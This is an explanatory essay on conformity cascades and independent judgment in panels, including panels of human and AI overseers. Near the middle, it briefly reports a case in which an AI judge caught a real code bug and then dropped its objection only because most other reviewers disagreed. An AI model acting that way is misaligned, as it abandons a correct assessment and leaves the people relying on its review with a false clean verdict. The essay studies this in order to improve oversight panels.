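# Independent judgment before group discussion: how panels of people and AI systems can avoid conformity cascades

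## Why does it matter whether panel members judge independently?

Juries, medical advisory committees, grant boards and safety review teams all have several members look at a case, then combine their verdicts into a single decision by a rule such as majority vote. Members judge independently when each forms and records a verdict before learning what any other member thinks. They conform when they move their stated judgment toward that of others, either to fit in or because the others seem to know better. Statisticians, psychologists and political theorists have long studied how conformity affects a group's accuracy, and computer scientists now study it in panels of AI models.

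Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and seven reviewers must approve or reject it. All seven have read the trial results. Four lean toward rejection because the system missed several strokes in older patients, and three lean toward approval. They vote aloud in turn, and the first two speakers favor approval. The third leans mildly toward rejection, but she reasons that two careful colleagues must have weighed the missed strokes and found them tolerable, so she approves too. The fourth also leans toward rejection but gives way after hearing three approvals. The last three reviewers also approve, making the recorded vote 7 to 0.

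Now suppose the same people get the same file, but each writes a verdict on a slip of paper before anyone speaks. The verdicts are 4 to 3 against.

Nobody in this story was foolish, and either decision could have been right (perhaps the missed strokes were tolerable). But the slips give the hospital seven readings of the evidence, while the spoken vote may give it little more than two, plus five people's opinion of those two. The spoken vote still looks like stronger evidence because it was unanimous.

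### Why pooling works

The best-known case of pooled judgment comes from Francis Galton's *Vox Populi* (1907), an article about a weight-judging competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. Competitors wrote down their estimates of what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the closest won prizes. Galton, a statistician, ranked the 787 usable estimates. The middle one was 1,207 lb and the ox weighed 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8 percent. Galton thought the conditions had helped because the judgments were "unbiassed by passion and uninfluenced by oratory" and the hope of a prize gave everyone a reason to try.

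The crowd did better than Galton reported. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found copying errors in the published figures. The corrected median guess was 1,208 lb, and the mean was 1,197 lb, exactly the weight of the ox. But the crowd was unusually well qualified. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied to Galton that most of the entrants were probably butchers, farmers and other men who judged cattle for a living.

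For yes-or-no decisions, the standard argument for independence is a theorem published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that all voters have the same probability of being right, that this probability exceeds one half, and that whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether any other is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the (odd) number of voters grows. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 78 percent of the time on a panel of three, 87 percent on a panel of seven, and 97 percent on a panel of twenty-one. The majority does better than a single judge because a panel of seven, for example, is wrong only when at least four members err on the same case,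 and independent errors seldom coincide that often.

Copying quickly removes most of this gain. If one of the seven speaks first, and each of the other six copies that verdict half the time and judges alone the other half, the majority is right about 73 percent of the time, only three percentage points more than the first speaker alone. *Jury Theorems*, a survey chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, gives the limit on copying for very large groups with an opinion leader of this kind. When the leader is wrong, another member gets the case right only by not copying and then judging correctly. If *c* is the chance of copying and *p* the chance of judging correctly alone, that happens with probability (1 − *c*)*p*. The majority in a very large group reliably overcomes the leader's mistake only if this probability exceeds one half, that is, if *c* is below 1 − 1/(2*p*). For judges who are right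 70 percent of the time, the limit is about 29 percent. Above it, no number of added members makes the group close to certain of being right.

When the verdicts are numbers, such as risk scores or cost estimates, an exact identity takes the place of the theorem:

*squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates*

The variance here is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. Suppose three panel members estimate a quantity as 50, 70 and 90, and its true value is 80. The mean estimate is 70, so its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 900, 100 and 100, which average 366.7. The squared distances from the mean are 400, 0 and 400, so the variance is 266.7. Subtracting the variance from the average individual squared error gives 100, the squared error of the mean.

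In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, Krogh and Vedelsby derived the identity for groups of neural networks, allowing for unequal weights. Each member's error is the error of the mean plus that member's distance from the mean. Squaring and averaging these errors leaves no cross term, because the distances from the mean sum to zero. They concluded that a million identical networks carry no more information than one.

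Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, applied the identity to Galton's ox in his lecture slides and got 0.6 = 2,956.0 − 2,955.4. With Wallis's corrected weight and the standard deviation of about 62 lb that he cites from the statistician Karl Pearson, the left side is roughly zero and both terms on the right are about 3,830. Those terms are averages of squared errors, which a few wild guesses inflate. Their square roots are about 54 lb with Page's figures and 62 lb with Wallis's, while half of the guesses were between 1,162 and 1,236 lb, within 40 lb of the true weight. With either set of figures, nearly all of the individual error canceled out.

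A change that increases the variance of the estimates will usually change the average individual error too, so the identity does not prove that more disagreement makes a better group. Nobre and Fontanari (2020) make this point in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*. They also tested the idea by drawing thousands of random subgroups from about a hundred students' guesses of how many candies a jar held. The correlation between a subgroup's diversity and its error was close to zero.

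Conformity does not always make a group's answer worse, but it makes the result depend on who happens to influence the others, and it removes the disagreement that would have given an outsider reason to be careful. The change in average individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance, a relation that appears in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) and follows from subtracting the identity for the estimates before contact from the identity for those after it. Suppose the three estimators above all move to their common mean of 70. The average individual squared error falls from 366.7 to 100, but the group's answer does not improve. If instead the person who said 50 speaks first and the other two move halfway toward that figure, the estimates become 50, 60 and 70, and the squared error of the average rises from 100 to 400. If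 the person who said 90 speaks first and the others move halfway toward 90, the average lands exactly on the true value of 80.

*Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) tested pooled judgment beyond the famous examples, putting 1,000 questions from 50 subject areas to nearly 2,000 people online. On a single question, the crowd's answer was more accurate than about 65 percent of individual answers, a useful but modest advantage. Over a whole subject area of 20 questions, the crowd ranked at about the 85th percentile, because even the best individuals sometimes did badly and the crowd seldom did. A panel that rules on many cases likewise gains mostly by being more consistent than its individual members.

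### How members lose independence

The third reviewer in the hospital story changed her vote because she took her colleagues' choices as evidence about the system. That can be sensible, since they may have noticed something she missed. But the next person may then make the same inference from her vote, even though it adds no new evidence. A run of such decisions is an information cascade, in which sensible people follow earlier choices and ignore what they privately know.

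A reviewer can also go along with the group without changing his mind. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes the belief that others have better information from the discomfort of acting against the crowd. A reviewer who votes to approve a system only to fit in still thinks it is dangerous, and he may well vote to reject it on a secret ballot five minutes later. A reviewer who inferred from the others' votes that it was safe would still vote to approve it.

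Anchoring is the pull of a first number or opinion on later judgments. It can happen even when no one defers to the first speaker or feels uncomfortable disagreeing. If someone opens by estimating the system's miss rate at 2 percent, the others may adjust up or down from that figure, but not far enough. The anchor can also come from outside the panel. A staff memo with a recommended score on its first page can pull all seven reviewers toward that score before they meet, and collecting their judgments on sealed slips would not remove the bias.

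Members concerned about their reputation worry about what the chair, their profession or the newspapers will think of their vote. This worry can influence them before anyone has spoken, if they can guess which verdict the chair would like, and even in a sealed ballot, if the names come out afterwards. *Four failures of deliberating groups* traces cascades and several other errors of group discussion to informational signals, reputational pressure, or both, either of which keeps members from disclosing what they know.

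These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside because they all lead to agreement, but they call for different remedies. Hiding earlier votes prevents members from drawing inferences from them or anchoring on them. It helps much less when a member fears the published record, though hiding names may help with that. Reminding members that the early speakers had no special information should make them infer less from those speakers' votes, but would leave their wish to fit in largely unchanged.

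### What independence cannot fix

The same things can influence all of a panel's members even when they judge in complete secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that votes are statistically independent just because no vote influenced another. Jurors hear the same witnesses, scientists trained in one method share its blind spots, and a hot room dulls everyone in it. These common causes make members more likely to be right or wrong together.

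Suppose the seven reviewers are again right 70 percent of the time overall, but the file is misleading in one case out of five, for example because the trial left out the patients on whom the system fails. Each reviewer is right five times in six on the ordinary cases and one time in six on the misleading ones. Even if they vote in sealed envelopes, the majority is right only about 79 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent under Condorcet's formula. Adding reviewers can't raise this above 80 percent, because a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong answer on the misleading cases. Dietrich and Spiekermann build their preferred jury theorem on this point. In their version, larger groups still do better, but the limit is below certainty unless members are competent on every kind of case.

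The same is true of estimates of quantities. Nobre and Fontanari had 139 students independently guess the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. For the strip, a familiar kind of judgment, the average guess was 22.0 cm and the true length was 22.4 cm. For the book, the average was 561 pages and the true number was 784, an error of 28 percent, and more than a third of the students came closer than the average. In the candy-jar experiment, the average guess was 531 for a jar of 636. Random groups of five came within 5 percent of the truth 14 percent of the time, and the chance fell toward zero as groups grew, because averaging removed the scatter in the guesses but not their shared bias.

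Panels of AI models seem especially prone to shared bias. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent votes. Correcting a shared bias requires members with different training or evidence, or a colleague who mentions a fact missing from everyone else's files. The chance of hearing such a fact is a reason to let panel members talk.

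### When to impose independence

A panel can protect independence before its discussion, during it, or at the vote, and each does a different job.

Members write down their verdicts before the discussion, ideally with their reasons and level of confidence, because the panel can't capture later what each person thought on the evidence alone. Members may still change their minds, but the chair will know that the panel began split 4 to 3, for example.

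During the discussion, members can share facts but withhold their verdicts. A reviewer may tell the others that the trial included only forty patients over the age of eighty, but not that she intends to reject. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that this kind of discussion should improve a majority's judgment, because shared evidence ideally makes every voter more competent. The rule is hard to follow because people reveal their verdicts through their tone and which facts they choose to mention.

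Panel members can vote simultaneously so that nobody can copy an earlier vote. But this does little to protect independence if members have already learned each other's views in open discussion. Even with a secret ballot, the panel may have lost its independence well before the vote.

Some experiments combine these safeguards. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges assessing a debate between AI systems first chose the statement they believed correct and gave a confidence score, without contact with one another. They chose again after reading the debate. Only after this did they move on to open deliberation, deliberation with a forced consensus, or independent voting without deliberation. Because the researchers had both earlier answers, they could separate the effect of the debate from the effect of the other judges.

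The judges in that experiment included both people and AI models. An AI overseer is a person or an AI model that judges the output or behavior of an AI system, so a panel of AI overseers may consist of human experts, large language models, or both. The arithmetic of pooling their judgments is the same in each case, but the psychology may differ. A language model has no career to protect, and whether it yields to others for anything like human reasons is an open question. But language models do sometimes yield. In one case in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), an AI judge that had correctly caught a bug in a piece of code dropped its objection after seeing the other verdicts. The reason it gave was that most of the reviewers had found the code correct.

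## How can a series of sensible voters all go wrong?

The third hospital reviewer approved a system she had doubts about because two careful colleagues had already approved it. In the early 1990s, economists worked out what happens when people decide one after another and all reason this way. Even if each person makes the best possible use of what they know, the group can still settle on the wrong answer nearly as often as one person deciding alone.

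*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes two neighboring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people arrive one at a time. They all know that A has a 51 percent chance of being better, and each also has a private tip, as reliable as anyone else's. Ninety-nine of the tips favor B, but the one person with a tip for A arrives first and goes in. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51 percent and chooses A. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did, as does everyone after. All hundred people eat at A, even though the tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

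If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have known of two tips for B and one for A, and everyone after that would have gone to B. Ignoring it was the best choice for her, but it deprived the other ninety-eight people of her information. Banerjee calls this harm to others the "herd externality".

### A cascade step by step

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a model that is closer to a panel vote. Suppose fifteen reviewers must judge a system that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each has one private piece of evidence, called a signal, that points the right way two times in three. Given the truth about the system, the signals are independent. The reviewers vote aloud in turn, and each hears the earlier votes but not the evidence behind them. Each wants her own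 vote to be correct, and tosses a coin if she finds the evidence exactly balanced.

The first reviewer follows her own signal, so the second can infer it from her vote. He votes the same way if his signal agrees with hers. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin to decide his vote.

When the system is safe, the first reviewer approves with probability 2/3. If so, the second approves with probability 5/6, because his own signal is favorable two times in three, and when it isn't, he flips a coin and approves half the time. Both therefore approve with probability 2/3 × 5/6, or 5/9. When the system is unsafe, the same steps give 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9.

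| First two votes | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 5/9 | 2/9 |
| Both reject | 2/9 | 5/9 |
| One of each | 2/9 | 2/9 |

The third reviewer has now heard two approvals, which favor "safe" by odds of 5 to 2, but her own signal favors "unsafe" by 2 to 1. Combining them leaves odds of 5 to 4 that the system is safe, a probability of 56 percent, so she approves. She would also have approved with a favorable signal, so the fourth reviewer learns nothing from her vote and faces the same odds of 5 to 2 that she did. The same is true of every later reviewer, including the fifteenth, so the panel is in a cascade.

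If the first two votes differ, they cancel, and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first. But each new pair of votes has only a 2/9 chance of splitting, so a cascade starts after fewer than three votes on average. Each pair starts a wrong cascade with probability 2/9 and a right one with probability 5/9. The chance that the cascade is wrong is therefore 2/9 divided by 7/9, which is 2/7, or about 29 percent.

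A reviewer voting alone would be wrong 33 percent of the time. If all fifteen voted in secret on their own signals, the majority would be wrong only about 9 percent of the time. Letting the reviewers hear each other's votes loses most of what the other fourteen could have contributed. Even with more accurate reviewers, whose signals are right 80 percent of the time, the cascade is wrong in 14 percent of cases, while the majority in a secret vote of fifteen would be wrong in fewer than one case in 200.

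Some wrong cascades happen because the second reviewer flips a coin when the evidence is balanced. If he always follows his own signal instead, two matching votes carry more information, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 29 to 20 percent, which is still more than twice the error rate of the secret vote.

The reviewers could also keep some of the benefit of independence by hiding only the early votes. Banerjee argues that people who did not yet know their place in line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Suppose the first five of the fifteen reviewers vote in secret, and the other ten then hear those votes and vote in turn, as before. By the same arithmetic, the chance of a wrong result falls from 29 to about 19 percent.

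Cascades also depend on people seeing votes without the evidence behind them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research on cascades, compares the model with one in which each person sees all the earlier signals. In that version, the shared evidence keeps growing, and people eventually settle on the right choice. A yes-or-no vote conveys little of the voter's evidence because it looks the same whether the voter was nearly certain or almost undecided. Banerjee notes that when people choose from a fine enough scale, each choice can reveal exactly what the person knew, and herding need not occur. If the third reviewer said "56 percent likely to be safe" instead of "approve", the fourth could work out that the third reviewer's own evidence was unfavorable.

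### Why cascades break easily

Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that public information can break even a long cascade when it is weaker than one person's private signal, because the cascade rests on so little evidence. Suppose that after many approvals, an outside test that is right only 60 percent of the time indicates that the system is unsafe. The odds that the system is safe drop from 5:2 to 5:3. A reviewer whose own signal is unfavorable now calculates odds of 5:6 and votes to reject. Votes again depend on private evidence, so later reviewers can learn from them.

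This fragility distinguishes cascades from agreement that people reach because they fear punishment or enjoy fitting in, which tends to become firmer as more people join. It also lets occasional outside information help a lot. For signals that are right 75 percent of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that a line of 1,000 people ends in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time, or 98 percent if an average of ten public signals arrive along the way. But a panel that votes once in a single afternoon seldom gets new information between votes, so fragility helps mostly when someone reopens the decision later.

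### Voters who count the same evidence twice

A cascade is fragile only if people realize how little the later votes mean. The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin studied naive voters, who don't realize this because they assume that everyone before them voted purely on private evidence.

After ten approvals in a row, a naive reviewer in the example would count ten favorable signals and calculate odds of 1,024 to 1 that the system is safe, when the correct odds are still 5 to 2. She would vote to approve even if her own signal and a report from a laboratory that is right 99 percent of the time were both unfavorable.

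Naive voters also undo the advantage of announcing probabilities. The first member's announcement reflects only her own evidence, and the second member's combines her evidence with his own. A naive third member treats the two announcements as separate evidence, so he counts the first member's evidence twice. If everyone continues this way, the fourth member counts it four times and the tenth counts it 256 times, giving it as much weight as the evidence of the other nine members combined. Evidence is measured here by the logarithm of the odds, so that independent pieces add up.

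*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) compares naive and fully rational voters in a model of expert committees, fitted to votes on drug advisory panels of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the model, members' private evidence varies in strength, so a rational member with strong contrary evidence can still vote against the majority. A naive member is less likely to do so because she overrates the majority's evidence. For both kinds of voter, the committee's assessment was less accurate when members voted sequentially than when they voted simultaneously, but the loss was larger with naive voters. It was also larger when members' private evidence was poor, which is when a panel has the most to gain from pooling it.

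### Do people behave this way in the laboratory?

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the classic test in 1997. A random draw selected one of two states. Each participant received a private signal about the state and then, in random order, publicly guessed which it was. Participants earned money for their own correct guesses. Cascades formed, and Hung and Plott replicated the result in *Information Cascades* (2001).

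But people followed each other less than the theory predicts. Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-analysis found that participants often stuck to their own signal when the earlier choices should have outweighed it. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, describe this as a very robust result of most previous cascade experiments. Sticking to their own signal in these cases makes a person more likely to be wrong, but it helps everyone later in line, because a vote against the run reveals private evidence. Real panels may therefore lose less to cascades than the 29 percent figure suggests.

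However, Cavatorta and colleagues point out that the standard experiment can only detect people following others too little, because participants have almost no opportunity to follow others when they shouldn't. Once one option leads by two votes, in theory everyone should follow, and when it leads by one, a person with a contrary signal may reasonably choose either option.

In their own experiment, participants in groups of 3, 10 or 19 chose whether to invest in a project, using a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time. They saw how many earlier participants had invested, but not how many had declined or what their own place in line was. In theory, someone who sees no investments should follow her own signal, since she may well be first. In the larger groups, participants who saw no investments usually chose not to invest, and the researchers concluded that they gave their own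 signals too little weight. Yet participants also followed earlier investments too seldom. In groups of ten, anyone who saw four earlier investments should have invested regardless of their signal, but participants did so substantially less often than the theory predicts. How much people follow others seems to depend on what they can see, rather than on a fixed tendency to follow too much or too little. A panel in which members may keep quiet could have a similar problem if the others take silence for disapproval.

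### When a vote matters

The main theoretical objection to applying cascade models to votes rests on the fact that a panel member gets whatever the panel decides, whereas someone who picks a restaurant eats there whatever the people behind her do.

A panel member's vote usually makes no difference to the panel's decision. It matters only when she is "pivotal", meaning that the other votes are split so that hers decides the result. If she cares only about the panel's decision, she should therefore ask what would be true if she were pivotal, and vote as if it were true. *Information Aggregation and Equilibrium Selection in Committees* (Ali, Goeree and colleagues, 2007) credits David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks with the key observation, made in 1996, that the best way to vote on a committee is usually not the best way to decide alone.

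Under a unanimity rule, a voter may have reason to vote against her own evidence even if nobody has spoken to her. Suppose six jurors vote in secret, and a conviction requires all six votes. A juror whose own evidence suggests innocence can change the result only if the other five vote to convict. But if all five do, their evidence probably points to guilt and outweighs hers. Ali and colleagues found similar behavior in six-person laboratory committees with secret votes, where participants whose signal indicated innocence voted to convict about half the time.

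*Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (Dekel and Piccione, 2000) applies pivotal reasoning to votes cast in turn. Suppose the fifteen reviewers now decide by majority and care only about the panel's decision. The third has heard two approvals and has an unfavorable signal. Her vote matters only if the other fourteen split 7 to 7, which requires five approvals and seven rejections from the twelve reviewers after her. If the others all vote on their own signals, the seven favorable and seven unfavorable signals cancel, so she should vote on her own signal, as she would in a secret ballot. The two early approvals are evidence that the system is safe, but later rejections offset them in the only case where her vote can change the result.

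Dekel and Piccione proved this for any order of voting. Suppose that in a simultaneous vote, all members use the same strategy, it draws on their private information, and no member could do better by changing hers alone. Then no member could do better by changing hers alone when they vote in turn, either. The fifteen reviewers could therefore vote aloud and still be wrong only 9 percent of the time. When the vote must be unanimous, essentially every such stable pattern of voting is the same in any order. Dekel and Piccione also warn against reading too much into agreement at the end of a vote. Once eight of fifteen reviewers have approved, the remaining seven cannot change the result, so the panel's decision is no worse if they ignore their own evidence.

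The proof assumes that there are two options and that members' information is equally good. If some members are better informed, it matters who cast the earlier votes as well as how many there were, and the equivalence can fail. More importantly, the theorem shows that sensible voters *can* ignore the earlier votes, not that they will. *Herding with Collective Preferences* (Ali and Kartik, 2011) proves that herding can also be stable among voters who care only about the group's decision, partly because they expect each other to herd. If everyone after the third reviewer is going to follow the early lead whatever she does, her vote can't change the decision, and she loses nothing by joining in. Herding also takes much less reasoning, since each voter chooses whatever looks best on the evidence so far. Ali and Kartik add that an early vote can strongly influence such a group even if it doesn't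 count toward the result, as in a straw poll.

Experiments partly support the objection. Hung and Plott ran a second version of the classic test, in which participants earned money when the majority was right, regardless of their own guess. Cascades became much rarer. Participants may have worked out when their own guess would decide the majority, or they may have seen that honest guesses would help the group. Either way, caring about the joint result made them more willing to reveal their own evidence.

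Ali and colleagues compared secret and sequential votes in committees of three and six that needed unanimity to convict, with 222 participants across all treatments. Participants voted to convict despite a signal of innocence at broadly similar rates under the two procedures, as Dekel and Piccione's theory suggests. But six-person committees convicted more often when members voted in turn. They convicted the innocent 13 percent of the time and the guilty 33 to 38 percent of the time, compared with 1 to 3 percent and 27 percent in secret votes. Later voters may have copied earlier votes to convict. This is only weak evidence of cascades, because the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, and some of the groups they compared came from different universities ten years apart.

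### Wanting to be on the winning side

Pivotal reasoning has less influence if members care about anything besides the decision. In the model in Callander's *Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting* (2007), voters want the better candidate to win but also like to have voted for the winner. An early lead then attracts votes both as evidence of quality and as a forecast of who will win. Callander shows that with an unlimited sequence of such voters, there is an equilibrium in which a bandwagon is certain to start. It may start later than in the simple cascade model, where one starts after the first vote or two, because each voter still has some chance of deciding the election and therefore some reason to use her own information. In his earlier thesis, *Voting and Electoral Competition* (2002), Callander found that momentum arose in his model only when voters wanted to side with the winner.

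The third version of Hung and Plott's experiment created a similar motive by paying participants more for matching the majority than for being right, and substantial cascades returned. With the same kind of private signal and the same public announcements, the number of cascades depended on what people were paid for.

In Callander's model, simultaneous voting does better when the race is close, but sequential voting does better when one candidate is clearly ahead, because the bandwagon then forms behind the stronger candidate. A panel asked a difficult question probably resembles the close race more often.

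Which model fits a panel therefore depends on what its members want and how their votes affect the decision. Dekel and Piccione's argument is strongest when a fixed majority binds everyone and members care only about the outcome. Many expert panels only advise. The FDA, for example, makes its own decision after its committees vote, so no single vote is necessarily decisive, and the agency may interpret a 9 to 6 result differently from a 15 to 0 one. Members also vote under their own names and may want their individual votes to prove correct, as Newham and Midjord assume in their model. A member who wants this has much the same reason to follow earlier votes as the diner choosing between two restaurants.

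## Does seeing other people's answers make a crowd less accurate?

In the cascade models, people hear earlier votes before they answer. Many panels use a milder procedure in which all members first answer alone, then see the others' answers and may revise their own. Whether this makes the panel less accurate depends partly on what one measures. Most members can improve while the average answer stays the same, and members can improve on the whole while majority votes get worse.

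### The Zurich experiment

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known warning against showing people each other's answers. The researchers asked 144 students in Zurich, in twelve sessions of twelve, six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in Switzerland in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered every question in five rounds. On two questions, the students learned nothing about the others' answers between rounds. On another two, they saw the average of all twelve answers from the previous round, and on the remaining two, everyone's answers from every previous round.

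The researchers paid students for any answer within 40 percent of the truth, and paid more for closer ones. Students gained nothing by agreeing with each other unless it brought them closer to the truth, and they felt none of the face-to-face pressure of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments.

When students could see others' answers, the variance of the answers fell sharply over five rounds, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly.

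The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. To measure this, the researchers sorted the twelve answers and counted how many they had to remove from each end before the remaining answers no longer enclosed the true value. A group scored six if the true value lay between the two middle answers, and zero if it lay outside the range of all twelve. Seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one point.

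Students rated their confidence after the first and fifth answers, and those who had seen others' answers gained more confidence than those who had not. If the seven hospital reviewers exchanged estimates of the system's miss rate in this way, the chair would end up with similar estimates from more confident reviewers, and the average would be about as accurate as before.

The Zurich group's error fell slightly when students learned about each other's answers, mostly when they saw only the average. Later papers sometimes make this result sound worse than it was. Simoiu and colleagues, for example, describe the students as converging on worse answers.

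### Better members, same average

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that the students' individual answers became more accurate when they saw other people's. This follows from the squared-error identity when the variance falls and the group's error stays the same. Farrell also noted that more accurate answers earned the students more money, and linked this to their higher confidence.

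Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed that individuals had improved and said they had expected it. But the students learned what they had earned only after rating their confidence, so the money can't explain their confidence. Rauhut and colleagues were mainly concerned about an outsider who consults the group, sees some remaining disagreement and a lot of confidence, and concludes that the truth lies somewhere in the middle. That guess is reasonable after the first round but worse after the fifth. They called this "collective tunnel vision".

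Which side matters more depends on who will use the answers. If each reviewer goes back to a different hospital and makes her own decision there, Farrell's result is a benefit, because each decides with a better estimate than before. If one hospital will average the seven estimates, it gains nothing from the improvement, because it could have computed the same average from the first answers and also seen how much the reviewers disagreed.

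### The choice of average

The claim that the Zurich groups did not improve also depends on how one averages their answers. When the students estimated Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometer, their first answers had a median of 130 but a mean of 2,644, because a few guesses were enormous. Across all six questions, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first answer only 21 percent of the time, so by that measure there was little wisdom of the crowd to undermine.

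Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers and converts the result back. This gives huge guesses much less weight. The geometric mean of the population density guesses was 132, and overall the geometric mean was closer to the truth than individual first answers 77 percent of the time.

This is a sensible choice for skewed answers, but influence affects the two means differently. Suppose three people estimate a quantity as 50, 100 and 1,600. The ordinary mean is 583 and the geometric mean is 200. If each person sees the ordinary mean and moves halfway toward it, the ordinary mean stays at 583, but the geometric mean rises to 491 and the median rises from 100 to 342. If the true value is 500, a researcher who uses the ordinary mean will report that influence had no effect, while one who uses the geometric mean or the median will report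 a large improvement.

Lorenz and colleagues attribute the slight improvement in their data to the average shown on the students' screens. It was an arithmetic mean, higher than most of the students' answers, so it drew those answers upward. This helped because the geometric mean of the first answers was below the truth on all six questions.

Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) generalized this argument in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*. Schweitzer had also worked on the Zurich experiment. They simulated 100 people with a skewed distribution of opinions, each drawn both toward the crowd's mean and back toward their own first opinion. They varied the strength of both pulls and how far the crowd started from the truth. They concluded that whether influence helps or harms a crowd depends on how accurate and how diverse the crowd is at the start.

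For the three estimators above, influence raises the geometric mean from 200 toward 583. If the truth is 600, more influence always makes the group more accurate. If it is 150, any influence makes the group less accurate. If it is 300, a little influence helps, but too much moves the mean too far above the truth. A panel facing a single new question can't tell which of these cases it is in, though one that has judged many similar questions may know that it usually guesses too low.

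### Who influences whom

In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment, which is also a chapter of Becker's thesis, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018). They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food. Most participants belonged to networks of 40. In thirteen decentralized networks, everyone had the same number of neighbors. In thirteen centralized ones, a randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. People in both kinds of network answered alone, then twice saw the average of their neighbors' answers and revised their own. The other 320 participants revised their answers twice without seeing anyone else's.

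In the decentralized networks, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43 percent, so people converged much as they had in Zurich, but this time the group also became more accurate. The average individual error fell by 23 percent, the error of the group's median by 12 percent and that of its mean by 10 percent. Among people who revised alone, individual error fell by only 3 percent, and the group's mean and median did not become significantly more accurate. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect such a gain.

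To explain the gain, he uses a model in which each person takes a weighted average:

*new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average of neighbors' estimates*

The weight α measures how firmly a person holds to her own answer. Suppose three people who all see each other's answers estimate a quantity as 90, 60 and 30, and the truth is 90. If α is 0.6 for everyone, the estimates become 72, 60 and 48, and the mean stays at 60. But if the first person has an α of 0.9, she moves only to 85.5, and the mean rises to 64.5. The average improves as long as people who are closer to the truth tend to revise less, even if nobody in the group knows who is right.

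In the experiment, people with larger initial errors made larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.41. Part of this correlation arose because inaccurate people's answers were farther from their neighbors' answers, so they had farther to move. When the researchers held that distance constant, the correlation was still 0.25. The decentralized groups in which this tendency was strongest also improved the most.

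In the centralized networks, it made little difference, because the central person's answer dominated. The group's average usually moved toward her initial answer (the correlation was 0.92), which improved the group's accuracy only when that was also toward the truth. Centralized groups were as likely to lose accuracy as to gain it. The participants didn't know the shape of their network, so they could not allow for one person's greater influence. Members of a real panel usually know who the chair is, but that may make them defer more.

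A dominant member can sometimes help. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the Zurich and network studies. Groups did better with concentrated influence when their first answers were strongly skewed, and with evenly spread influence when the answers were closer to a bell curve. This is because a few wild guesses can badly distort the mean of a skewed set of answers, but a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one of them. In the population density question, an extreme case, a student who guessed 130 was much closer to the truth than the mean of 2,644. But a panel can also protect against wild guesses by taking the median, which doesn't give anyone extra influence.

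### Why yes-or-no verdicts are different

A person who estimated 30 can compromise by moving to 48, but a reviewer who must approve or reject a system can only keep her vote or switch it.

*The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) tested how seeing other people's votes affects a group's accuracy. In 60 trials with 20 people each, participants voted on questions such as whether more or less than 60 percent of Americans think science and technology improve our lives. They then saw how the others had voted and could change their votes. The share of correct votes rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points in the 33 groups that began with a correct majority, and fell by 6.3 points in the 26 that began with a wrong majority. In one group, support for the wrong answer rose from 53 to 74 percent.

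People who were wrong switched more often than people who were right, 21 percent compared with 13 percent. When people exchange estimates, a difference like that improves the average. In a vote, it usually isn't enough to improve the result, because people seldom abandon an answer that most others share. Suppose twelve people are wrong and eight are right. If two of the eight switch to the wrong answer and one of the twelve switches to the right one, the wrong majority grows to thirteen.

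If the initial majority only grows, a decision by simple majority stays the same. A hospital panel that begins 4 to 3 against the system and ends 6 to 1 against it would reject it on either vote. But the 6 to 1 vote looks like much stronger evidence and may discourage further checking. Under a rule that requires a two-thirds majority or unanimity, the extra votes can also change the decision.

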